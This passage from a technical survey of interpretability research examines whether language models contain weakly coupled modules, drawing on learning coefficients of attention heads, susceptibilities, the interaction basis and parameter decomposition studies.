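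If two heads in a layer always attend to the same positions, only the sum of their two matrices affects the output. The sum has rank 64, which gives 64 × 512 − 64² = 28,672 effective parameters, whereas measuring the two heads separately gives 30,720. The excess of 2,048 equals the number of free directions, 2d², from mixing the heads' value vectors, but is only 7% of the total.

Heads may go through such a phase during training. In the experiments in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all the heads first focused on the statistically most important positions and later specialised in different patterns. In a simplified regression model of this process, one head learns a new pattern while the others compensate.

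### Sixteen heads and their functions

Wang and colleagues' model has two layers and about 3 million parameters. It has attention heads but lacks the layers of ordinary neurons that transformers usually contain. It learned to predict the next token in text from the Pile, a large public dataset of web pages, articles, code and other writing. The researchers classified each head by what it attends to and which predictions get worse without it.

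| Type | First layer | Second layer | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | attends to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | attends to the current token |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | predicts common sequences, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from" |

To estimate a head's coefficient, Wang and colleagues used the sampling method of Lau and colleagues but let only that head's weights vary. They repeated this at many points in training to get a curve for each head. The curves began alike and then diverged, and a standard clustering algorithm grouped them largely by head type. With only eight curves per layer, the usual measures of cluster quality were of little use, and Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. The clusters still fitted three further training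 runs fairly well, though in one case a previous-token head was assigned to the current-token cluster.

In the second layer, the heads with low final coefficients follow simple rules, such as induction or closing brackets, while those with high coefficients memorise many multigrams. To count multigrams, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 predictions that worsened most, and counted the distinct patterns among them. For the main bracket-matching head, 98% of these predictions closed a bracket, quotation mark or similar pair. The method can rank the heads but not measure how much each has memorised, because 1,000 predictions can contain at most 1,000 patterns.

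The two induction heads had almost the same final coefficient when the loss was measured on the training data, but on computer code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. Removing the head with the higher coefficient mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it specialises in code-like patterns.

The two induction heads also formed several thousand training steps apart. While studying this, Wang and colleagues estimated a joint coefficient on code, varying both heads' weights together. They used the joint curve only to date the heads' development and did not compare it with the sum of the separate coefficients, which would have tested for coupling.

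### A circuit across the layers

The restricted coefficients also helped locate a circuit that links multigram heads in the two layers. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and used the difference between its predictions and the two-layer model's as a loss. The coefficient for this loss mainly reflects information about simple patterns that one layer can predict. Partway through training, it began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads while still rising in the second layer. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first-layer heads were encoding less about simple patterns as they began to support the second layer.

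To test this on the bracket-matching head in the second layer, they replaced the outputs of the first layer's multigram heads with averages, but only where those outputs reached the bracket-matching head. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. How strongly these heads are coupled therefore depends on the data.

Two other observations are evidence for the shift. In the same stage of training, a score for how much second-layer heads use the output of first-layer heads rose for all the multigram heads. Individual patterns also moved between layers. For example, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases like "years ago" early in training, but a second-layer head did so by the end.

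The restricted coefficients suggested where to look for this coupling, and the intervention then showed that one head relied on the others. The coefficients alone did not establish the coupling, because a head's coefficient can fall either when another head takes over part of its function or when the head performs the same function in a more degenerate way.

### Adding up the heads

No one appears to have published a comparison of the sum of the heads' coefficients with the whole model's coefficient. Wang and colleagues plot the coefficients of the individual heads and of the whole model, but do not add up those of the heads. In every run, the multigram heads' coefficients began to fall after the second stage of training, but in some runs the whole model's coefficient had no corresponding stage of decline. This mismatch might be a sign of coupling, or other weights might have offset the heads'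 decline.

With a head size of 32, the sixteen attention heads contain about 524,000 weights, roughly a sixth of the model. Most of the other weights are in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to predictions. A fair test would let all sixteen heads vary together, hold everything else fixed, and compare the result with the sum of the results for each head alone.

Such a test would also need more accurate estimates than are currently available, because the order of the coefficients is not enough to show whether they add up. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee the values of their estimates, but they have reason to believe the heads are ordered correctly. The final ordering is very close to the one they got by replacing each head's output with its output on a different text.

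If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, the comparison would still work. The sampler's pull toward the trained weights does not act like a constant factor, however. With Wang and colleagues' settings, a direction in which the loss has second derivative h adds ½ · h/(h + 6.7), which is the formula for Chen and Murfet's estimates with 6.7 in place of 30. This changes what the comparison would show in the two simplest cases of coupling:

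| Loss and solution | Exact sum of parts | Exact whole | Estimated sum of parts | Estimated whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², both weights 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| w₁²w₂², both weights 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.001 |

Compensation would still be visible, but the sum would be about 1.25 times the whole instead of twice the whole. Blocking would be almost impossible to detect, because the pull keeps both weights so close to zero that their product hardly affects the loss.

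When h is far below 6.7, the estimate is roughly proportional to h. It then behaves like the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight. The trace of the whole equals the sum of the traces of its parts, however strongly the parts interact. If the heads' estimated coefficients did add up, the pull could be the reason.

A sum over heads that exceeded the joint estimate by more than the sampling error would be better evidence, because it would mean that at least some of the heads are coupled. Near a quadratic minimum, accurate estimates for the parts add up to at least the estimate for the whole, and the two are equal only if the loss has no mixed second derivatives between parts.

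The closest available measurement comes from removing heads rather than perturbing their weights. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The model's preference for the right name starts at 2.57, and the table shows how much it drops when certain heads are removed.

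| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads that copy the name | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| These 3 and their 8 backups | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The backup heads can take over when the main heads are removed, so the large drop comes only when both groups are removed. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate drops approximately added up to the joint one. The result for the main and backup heads resembles the blocking in w₁²w₂². However, removing a head is a much larger change than the small weight changes that determine a learning coefficient, so the heads' coefficients might still add up.

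### Grouping heads by their response to data

Later studies of the same small model examined how each head responds to slight changes in the training data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this response a susceptibility. Apart from a constant factor, it approximates the rate at which a head's restricted coefficient changes as one kind of text becomes more common.

They estimated a susceptibility for each head and each predicted token. The sampler varies the head's weights, and the susceptibility measures whether changes that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on that token. If these changes raise the token's loss more than on average, the susceptibility is negative and the head probably supports the prediction. If they tend to lower the token's loss, the susceptibility is positive and the head probably opposes the prediction.

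Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and ran a principal component analysis on each layer, which finds the main ways the heads' responses vary together.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.3% | 99.1% | all respond alike |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4% | the induction circuit against the rest |
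| Third | 0.7% | 0.1% | includes the heads that match brackets |

The induction circuit here consists of the two induction heads and the previous-token and current-token heads. These heads tend to support predictions that continue a repeated sequence, while the other heads tend to oppose those predictions. Although the second component accounts for little of the variance, it picked out the circuit in all four training runs and changed little when Baker and colleagues drew new samples of tokens.

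The grouping is less clear across layers. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed both layers together in *Embryology of a Language Model* and found that the second component was broadly positive for first-layer heads and negative for second-layer heads. The circuit's heads stood out mainly when compared with other heads in their own layer.

Two heads can respond similarly without being coupled. Two small networks illustrate this, each with an input x and two weights equal to 1. The first has two outputs, θ₁x and θ₂x, which should both equal x. The second has one output, θ₁θ₂x, which should also equal x. In each network, the two weights respond identically to any change in how often different inputs occur, so a susceptibility analysis would group them. But only in the second network can a change in one weight compensate for a change in the other.

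The method has this limitation because it varies the weights of one head at a time. One term in Baker and colleagues' formula comes from varying the whole network, and it measures how much the loss on each token then rises compared with the average. But this term differs between heads only by a factor that is the same for every token, so it cannot show which heads depend on one another. It may help explain why the first component is so dominant.

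Some structures may not belong to any small group of heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* mapped tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities across all sixteen heads lay close together, and followed the map through training. Spaces that follow other spaces came to form a separate region, with longer runs of spaces further out. This suggests that the model learned to count spaces, but the paper found no small set of heads responsible. The four training runs produced similar maps even though they used different heads for functions such as induction. If such structures are modules, their boundaries need not match those of the heads.

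Work on larger models has mostly grouped tokens instead of heads. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and found 510 clusters. The clusters tend to reflect a token's role. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall in different clusters from those that mark italics.

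About half the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder, another method, had found in a related model with 70 million parameters. Tokens in the same cluster also tended to stay close together in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder in more dimensions. Gordon and colleagues show that the models respond to many distinct patterns in the data, but the models would do so whether or not separate modules handled those patterns.

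Two other papers from 2026 use susceptibilities for different purposes. *Patterning* starts with a desired change in a model's structure and finds a change in the data that should produce it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* measures how the loss on one dataset responds to changes in another, so it does not compare components.

Researchers could test coupling directly with the same tools. Baker and colleagues already sampled each head separately and the whole model without restrictions, so researchers would only need to add runs in which two heads, or all sixteen, vary while the other weights stay fixed. The cost is moderate even for larger models. Sampling all 384 heads at a single point in training cost about $2,000 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and about $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

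## The search for weakly coupled parts in larger language models

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way to look for weakly interacting parts of a language model without assuming where their boundaries lie, since these parts may not be attention heads. Their method rewrites each layer's activations in new coordinates, called the interaction basis, and leaves out every direction that doesn't affect the output. It then measures how strongly directions in neighbouring layers affect one another and searches the resulting graph for modules.

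### The interaction basis

The construction has four steps for each layer:

1. Rotate the activations into their principal components, which are uncorrelated over the dataset, and drop the components that never vary.
2. Divide each remaining component by its root mean square. This step, known as whitening, gives all the components the same size, so any later rotation keeps them uncorrelated.
3. Compute how each output responds to a small change in each whitened component. Average the products of these responses over the dataset to get a Gram matrix, and rotate the components into its eigenvectors.
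4. Drop the eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, because small changes along them do not affect the output.

Suppose a layer has three activations. The third is always zero, and the first two are uncorrelated, with root mean squares of 10 and 1. The network's output is h₁ + 10h₂. Step 1 removes h₃. Whitening replaces the other two with u₁ = h₁/10 and u₂ = h₂, so the output becomes 10u₁ + 10u₂. The eigenvectors in step 3 point along u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, and the second has an eigenvalue of zero because moving along it leaves the output unchanged. Only u₁ + u₂ remains, which is proportional to the output, whereas principal components alone would have kept two directions.

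The method handles activations and gradients separately, which relies on two assumptions about the Hessian of the behavioural loss. The first is that activations and Jacobians vary independently across the data, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. The second is that layers are independent enough for each eigenvector of the Hessian to lie mostly within one layer. Bushnaq and colleagues call these assumptions strong, though Martens and Grosse had tested both in small networks and used them to approximate the Hessian with less computation.

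Two earlier examples show how the assumptions can fail. In the 100-by-100 layer with 10 activation dimensions and 5 Jacobian dimensions, the first assumption always gives 50 curved directions, but the true number can be as low as 10. For the loss (θ₁θ₂ − c)², with one weight in each layer and c nonzero, the Hessian has a flat direction along which the two weights compensate for each other. The second assumption removes the mixed derivative, which also removes the flat direction. The interaction basis therefore cannot account for compensation between layers.

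In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq and colleagues tested a variant that takes less compute. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, and in step 3 it uses the responses of the next layer's directions instead of those of the final output. It also multiplies each direction by its singular value, so that directions with more influence on the next layer are larger. In a deep linear network, this variant connects each direction to only one direction in the next layer. In practice, the variant and the original method gave similar results. For example, one small transformer needed 133 connections across its attention layer in the local basis and 131 in the original one.

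### The tests of 2024

The researchers measured the connection between two directions using integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient of the first direction with respect to the second as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the second direction's activation. The researchers took the root mean square of the results over the dataset, then removed connections, starting with the weakest, for as long as the network still performed well. As a baseline, they applied the same procedure to principal components.

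| Network | Performance to preserve | Connections needed, compared with principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition transformer, 5 runs | 99.9% accuracy | fewer across attention in all runs, fewer across the neuron layer in 3 |
| Image classifier, 5 runs | within 0.1 percentage points | fewer in every layer of every run |
| TinyStories-1M, a language model with 1 million parameters | loss within 0.1 | fewer across attention and neuron layers |
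| GPT-2 small | loss within 0.1 | slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results |

The clearest success was with the image classifier, which had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and sorted small photographs into six classes of animals and four of vehicles. In the run the researchers examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve its accuracy. The local basis also had a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

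The modular addition transformers were a better test of module-finding, because each frequency should form its own circuit. In one network the modules mostly matched the frequencies, but the researchers chose that network because it was the simplest of five, and they tuned a setting of the clustering algorithm. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the algorithm did not find modules reliably. Except in one run, the new directions were no more likely than principal components to represent a single frequency. The theory paper's conclusion describes the representations of toy networks as sparse, modular and interpretable, which is more favourable than these results.

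In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis while raising the loss by 0.1. That is a large rise, which they chose only to compare the two bases. Even 5% of the roughly 590,000 possible connections between two sets of 768 directions is about 29,000. The first four directions represented a token's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. Most of the others had no clear meaning. Apollo Research, where most of the team worked, concluded that the method found no modules or interpretable features in the language models.

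### Possible reasons for the negative result

The clustering algorithm was unreliable even on networks whose circuits for addition were already known, so its failure on GPT-2 is weak evidence that GPT-2 has no modules. The amount of data may also have mattered. The researchers computed the gradients for GPT-2 on 500 text sequences, but used 50,000 for TinyStories-1M, where the basis did better. They did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because they judged that even a similar improvement would not make the graph readable.

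A commenter on Apollo Research's summary suggested that saturated softmaxes might hide important connections. When one attention score is far above the rest, small changes in the scores hardly affect the output, so the gradient is close to zero even if the connection matters. According to the reply, averaging gradients along a path from a baseline gave qualitatively similar results, and two directions that always communicate through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit, although that bit can be important.

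Bushnaq and colleagues suspected a different assumption. The interaction basis has at most as many directions as a layer has dimensions, but language models may represent more features than that. This is possible if each feature is active only rarely, and interpretability researchers call it superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose a separate circuit reads each one:

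| Circuit | Weight on the horizontal direction | Weight on the vertical direction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The graph looks dense because five of the six possible connections are present. Two directions are also too few to give each of the three circuits its own. The circuits still work independently if only one feature is active at a time and each circuit does not respond to weak or negative signals, but a search over directions in activation space would miss this independence.

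Superposition is compatible with the earlier result that layers with few variables have many free directions. The three features span only two dimensions, so the unused dimensions leave as many weight directions free as they would with two features. Because of superposition, however, the number of directions freed this way is a poor guide to how many separate computations a layer supports.

Language models may have few weakly coupled modules. The 2024 tests cannot distinguish this from superposition, because both would produce a dense graph.

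### Decomposing the parameters

In January 2025, several of the same researchers began to split up a network's parameters instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wrote the parameter vector as a sum of components and trained them so that the network needs only a few on any one input. Each component should also be simple, spanning as few weight matrices and ranks as possible. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) summarise the motivation by saying that it is natural to look for mechanisms in the weights if gradient descent puts them there.

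The first method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, then ran the network again with only the most important ones. These estimates are fairly accurate in many cases but not all. Each component also took as much memory as the whole network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) introduced smaller pieces by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction of the activations and writes to one direction of the result. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the three circuits in the example above could each have their own subcomponents. A second neural network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is on each input.

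We should be able to reduce the subcomponents with an importance score of zero on an input to any fraction of their strength, in any combination, without changing the output. Each of these subcomponents therefore gives a free direction on that input. Requiring every combination to be harmless excludes directions that are free separately but not together, as in w₁²w₂². The behavioural loss instead averages over the dataset, so a direction counts as free only if it is free on practically all inputs.

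Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues scaled this approach up to a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Earlier work had covered a toy model of induction and a single layer of GPT-2 small. The team trained the new model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on text from the Pile. They also replaced some of the random reductions used during training with reductions chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible.

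The decomposition has a capacity of 38,912 subcomponents but uses only about 10,000, and on average 205 of them matter for any one token. The number in use appears to depend more on the model than on the settings. In four runs whose capacity varied by a factor of eight, that number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which replace a network's neuron layers with wider and sparser ones, used more features whenever their capacity increased.

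Each query and key subcomponent that the team plotted spans more than one attention head, so the parts found this way do not match heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention. A test that uses restricted learning coefficients to measure coupling between heads would therefore divide this mechanism in the wrong place.

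The decomposition is only approximate. The original model has a loss of 2.71, which becomes 2.84 under random reductions of the unimportant subcomponents and between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the important ones remain. The original model had reached the latter range after about a tenth of its training. An adversary does much more damage:

| Steps the adversary takes | Divergence from the original model's predictions |
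|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal together. The same happened on a smaller scale with the 100 weak links, each of which was harmless alone. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can add up random interference from otherwise inactive circuits. But they suspect that much greater robustness is possible, and they have no definite answer to how much is necessary.

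### Whether the components interact weakly

The 2026 paper includes a preliminary measurement of interactions between subcomponents that feed the same layer of neurons. The score for a pair is the overlap between the neurons the two subcomponents write to, multiplied by the overlap between the tokens on which they are important and strongly active. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1, while two subcomponents that write to the same neurons but never act on the same token score 0.

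Most pairs score far below 1. Many of the high scores are between subcomponents that a separate clustering step had already grouped into one component, and many others come from a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This is roughly the pattern expected from weakly coupled modules with some shared parts. The second layer is an exception, with many more interactions. It also has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers, and the team suspects that the decomposition went wrong there.

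However, the score does not measure how much an interaction affects the output. It also covers only subcomponents that meet at the same neurons, so it does not show how strongly components in different layers depend on one another. A case study of bracket closing suggests that this dependence can be strong. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs in either the second or third layer lowers this to 0.02 or less, because the third layer partly depends on information from the second to find an opening bracket.

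Two subcomponents in the later neuron layers interact more weakly. Removing one lowers the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. On a logarithmic scale, the separate drops of 1.24 and 0.81 add up to 2.05, while the joint drop is 2.48. The effects are therefore close to additive, but each subcomponent matters somewhat more when the other is missing.

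The bracket example also shows that a small circuit can easily appear self-contained. When the researchers switch off everything else, 14 subcomponents are enough to predict ">". When they instead reduce the others adversarially, these 14 fail completely, and a much larger set is needed.

Editing also gives evidence about whether parts are separable. The team changed what a single subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, with some effects on other text. Compared with this edit, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects, while fine-tuning on 10 examples did better on nearby text but worse on text in general. The team chose this behaviour because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it, so the result shows that some parts can change fairly independently,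 but not that most can.

It is also hard to tell how much of the weak interaction comes from the model and how much from the method. The method favours decompositions in which few subcomponents matter at once and the rest can be removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues speculate that this is why interactions are sparse, since many interacting subcomponents would be hard to remove freely. The subcomponents must add up to the original weights and reproduce the model's behaviour, so the method cannot produce arbitrary ones. But showing that the model's training favours weakly coupled parts would require comparing the model with a network that has random weights or one built to be non-modular.

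### Other evidence of modules in trained networks

According to Bushnaq and colleagues, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan et al., 2021) found that image classifiers had more modular weights after training than comparable random networks. This supports the idea that training produces some modularity, but many processes other than a preference for degeneracy could have the same effect.

The evidence from language models is less favourable. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) studied Llama and two related chat models. They treated pieces of the architecture as modules and linked two modules if both contributed to datasets that require the same skills. They estimated these contributions by pruning the models, then used a clustering algorithm to group the modules into communities.

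Each community had a distinct mix of skills, but the links between communities were extensive. The skills that clustered together did not match categories from cognitive science such as memory or language. Bhandari and colleagues compare this organisation to the brains of birds and small mammals, which in their account have specialised regions that rely heavily on one another.

Another experiment tested whether the communities were useful for training. Fine-tuning all the pieces worked best. Fine-tuning only the community that matched a dataset's skills changed the weights most, but it did not clearly improve accuracy more than fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen pieces. If each skill depended mainly on its own community, the matching community should have done better than a random set.

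However, the study does not measure coupling in the sense of the degeneracy argument. Two pieces can support the same skill without exchanging signals, and their learning coefficients might then add. A piece of the architecture can also contain parts of several weakly coupled mechanisms, as the attention heads in the 2026 decomposition did. The extensive links are therefore stronger evidence against modules that follow architectural boundaries than against modules that cut across them.

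Other researchers have produced modular networks by penalising connections. Biologists have proposed such penalties as a main reason for modularity in evolved networks. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, that steer an agent across a grid. They assigned every neuron a position and penalised each weight according to its size and the distance it spans. During training, they also moved neurons to positions that lowered the total penalty.

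As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules for axes of movement, such as one for left and right and another for up and down. In two tasks that involved avoiding obstacles, the modules eventually became fully independent. In a third, the agent had to reach one of two keys, and both modules continued to read which key was the target because both needed this information. The networks were less modular when Soligo and colleagues left out either the distance weighting or the relocation of neurons.

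The agent's success rate fell moderately with these modules. This fits the earlier calculation that degeneracy mainly decides between solutions with nearly equal loss. Training would need a separate incentive to favour a modular solution that performs noticeably worse. The experiments therefore show that modular solutions exist for these tasks, but not that ordinary training favours them.

The penalty also acts on the weights between individual neurons, so it encourages modules that line up with neurons. A network trained without the penalty could have similar modules along other directions, and its neurons would then look densely connected in a map of its weights.
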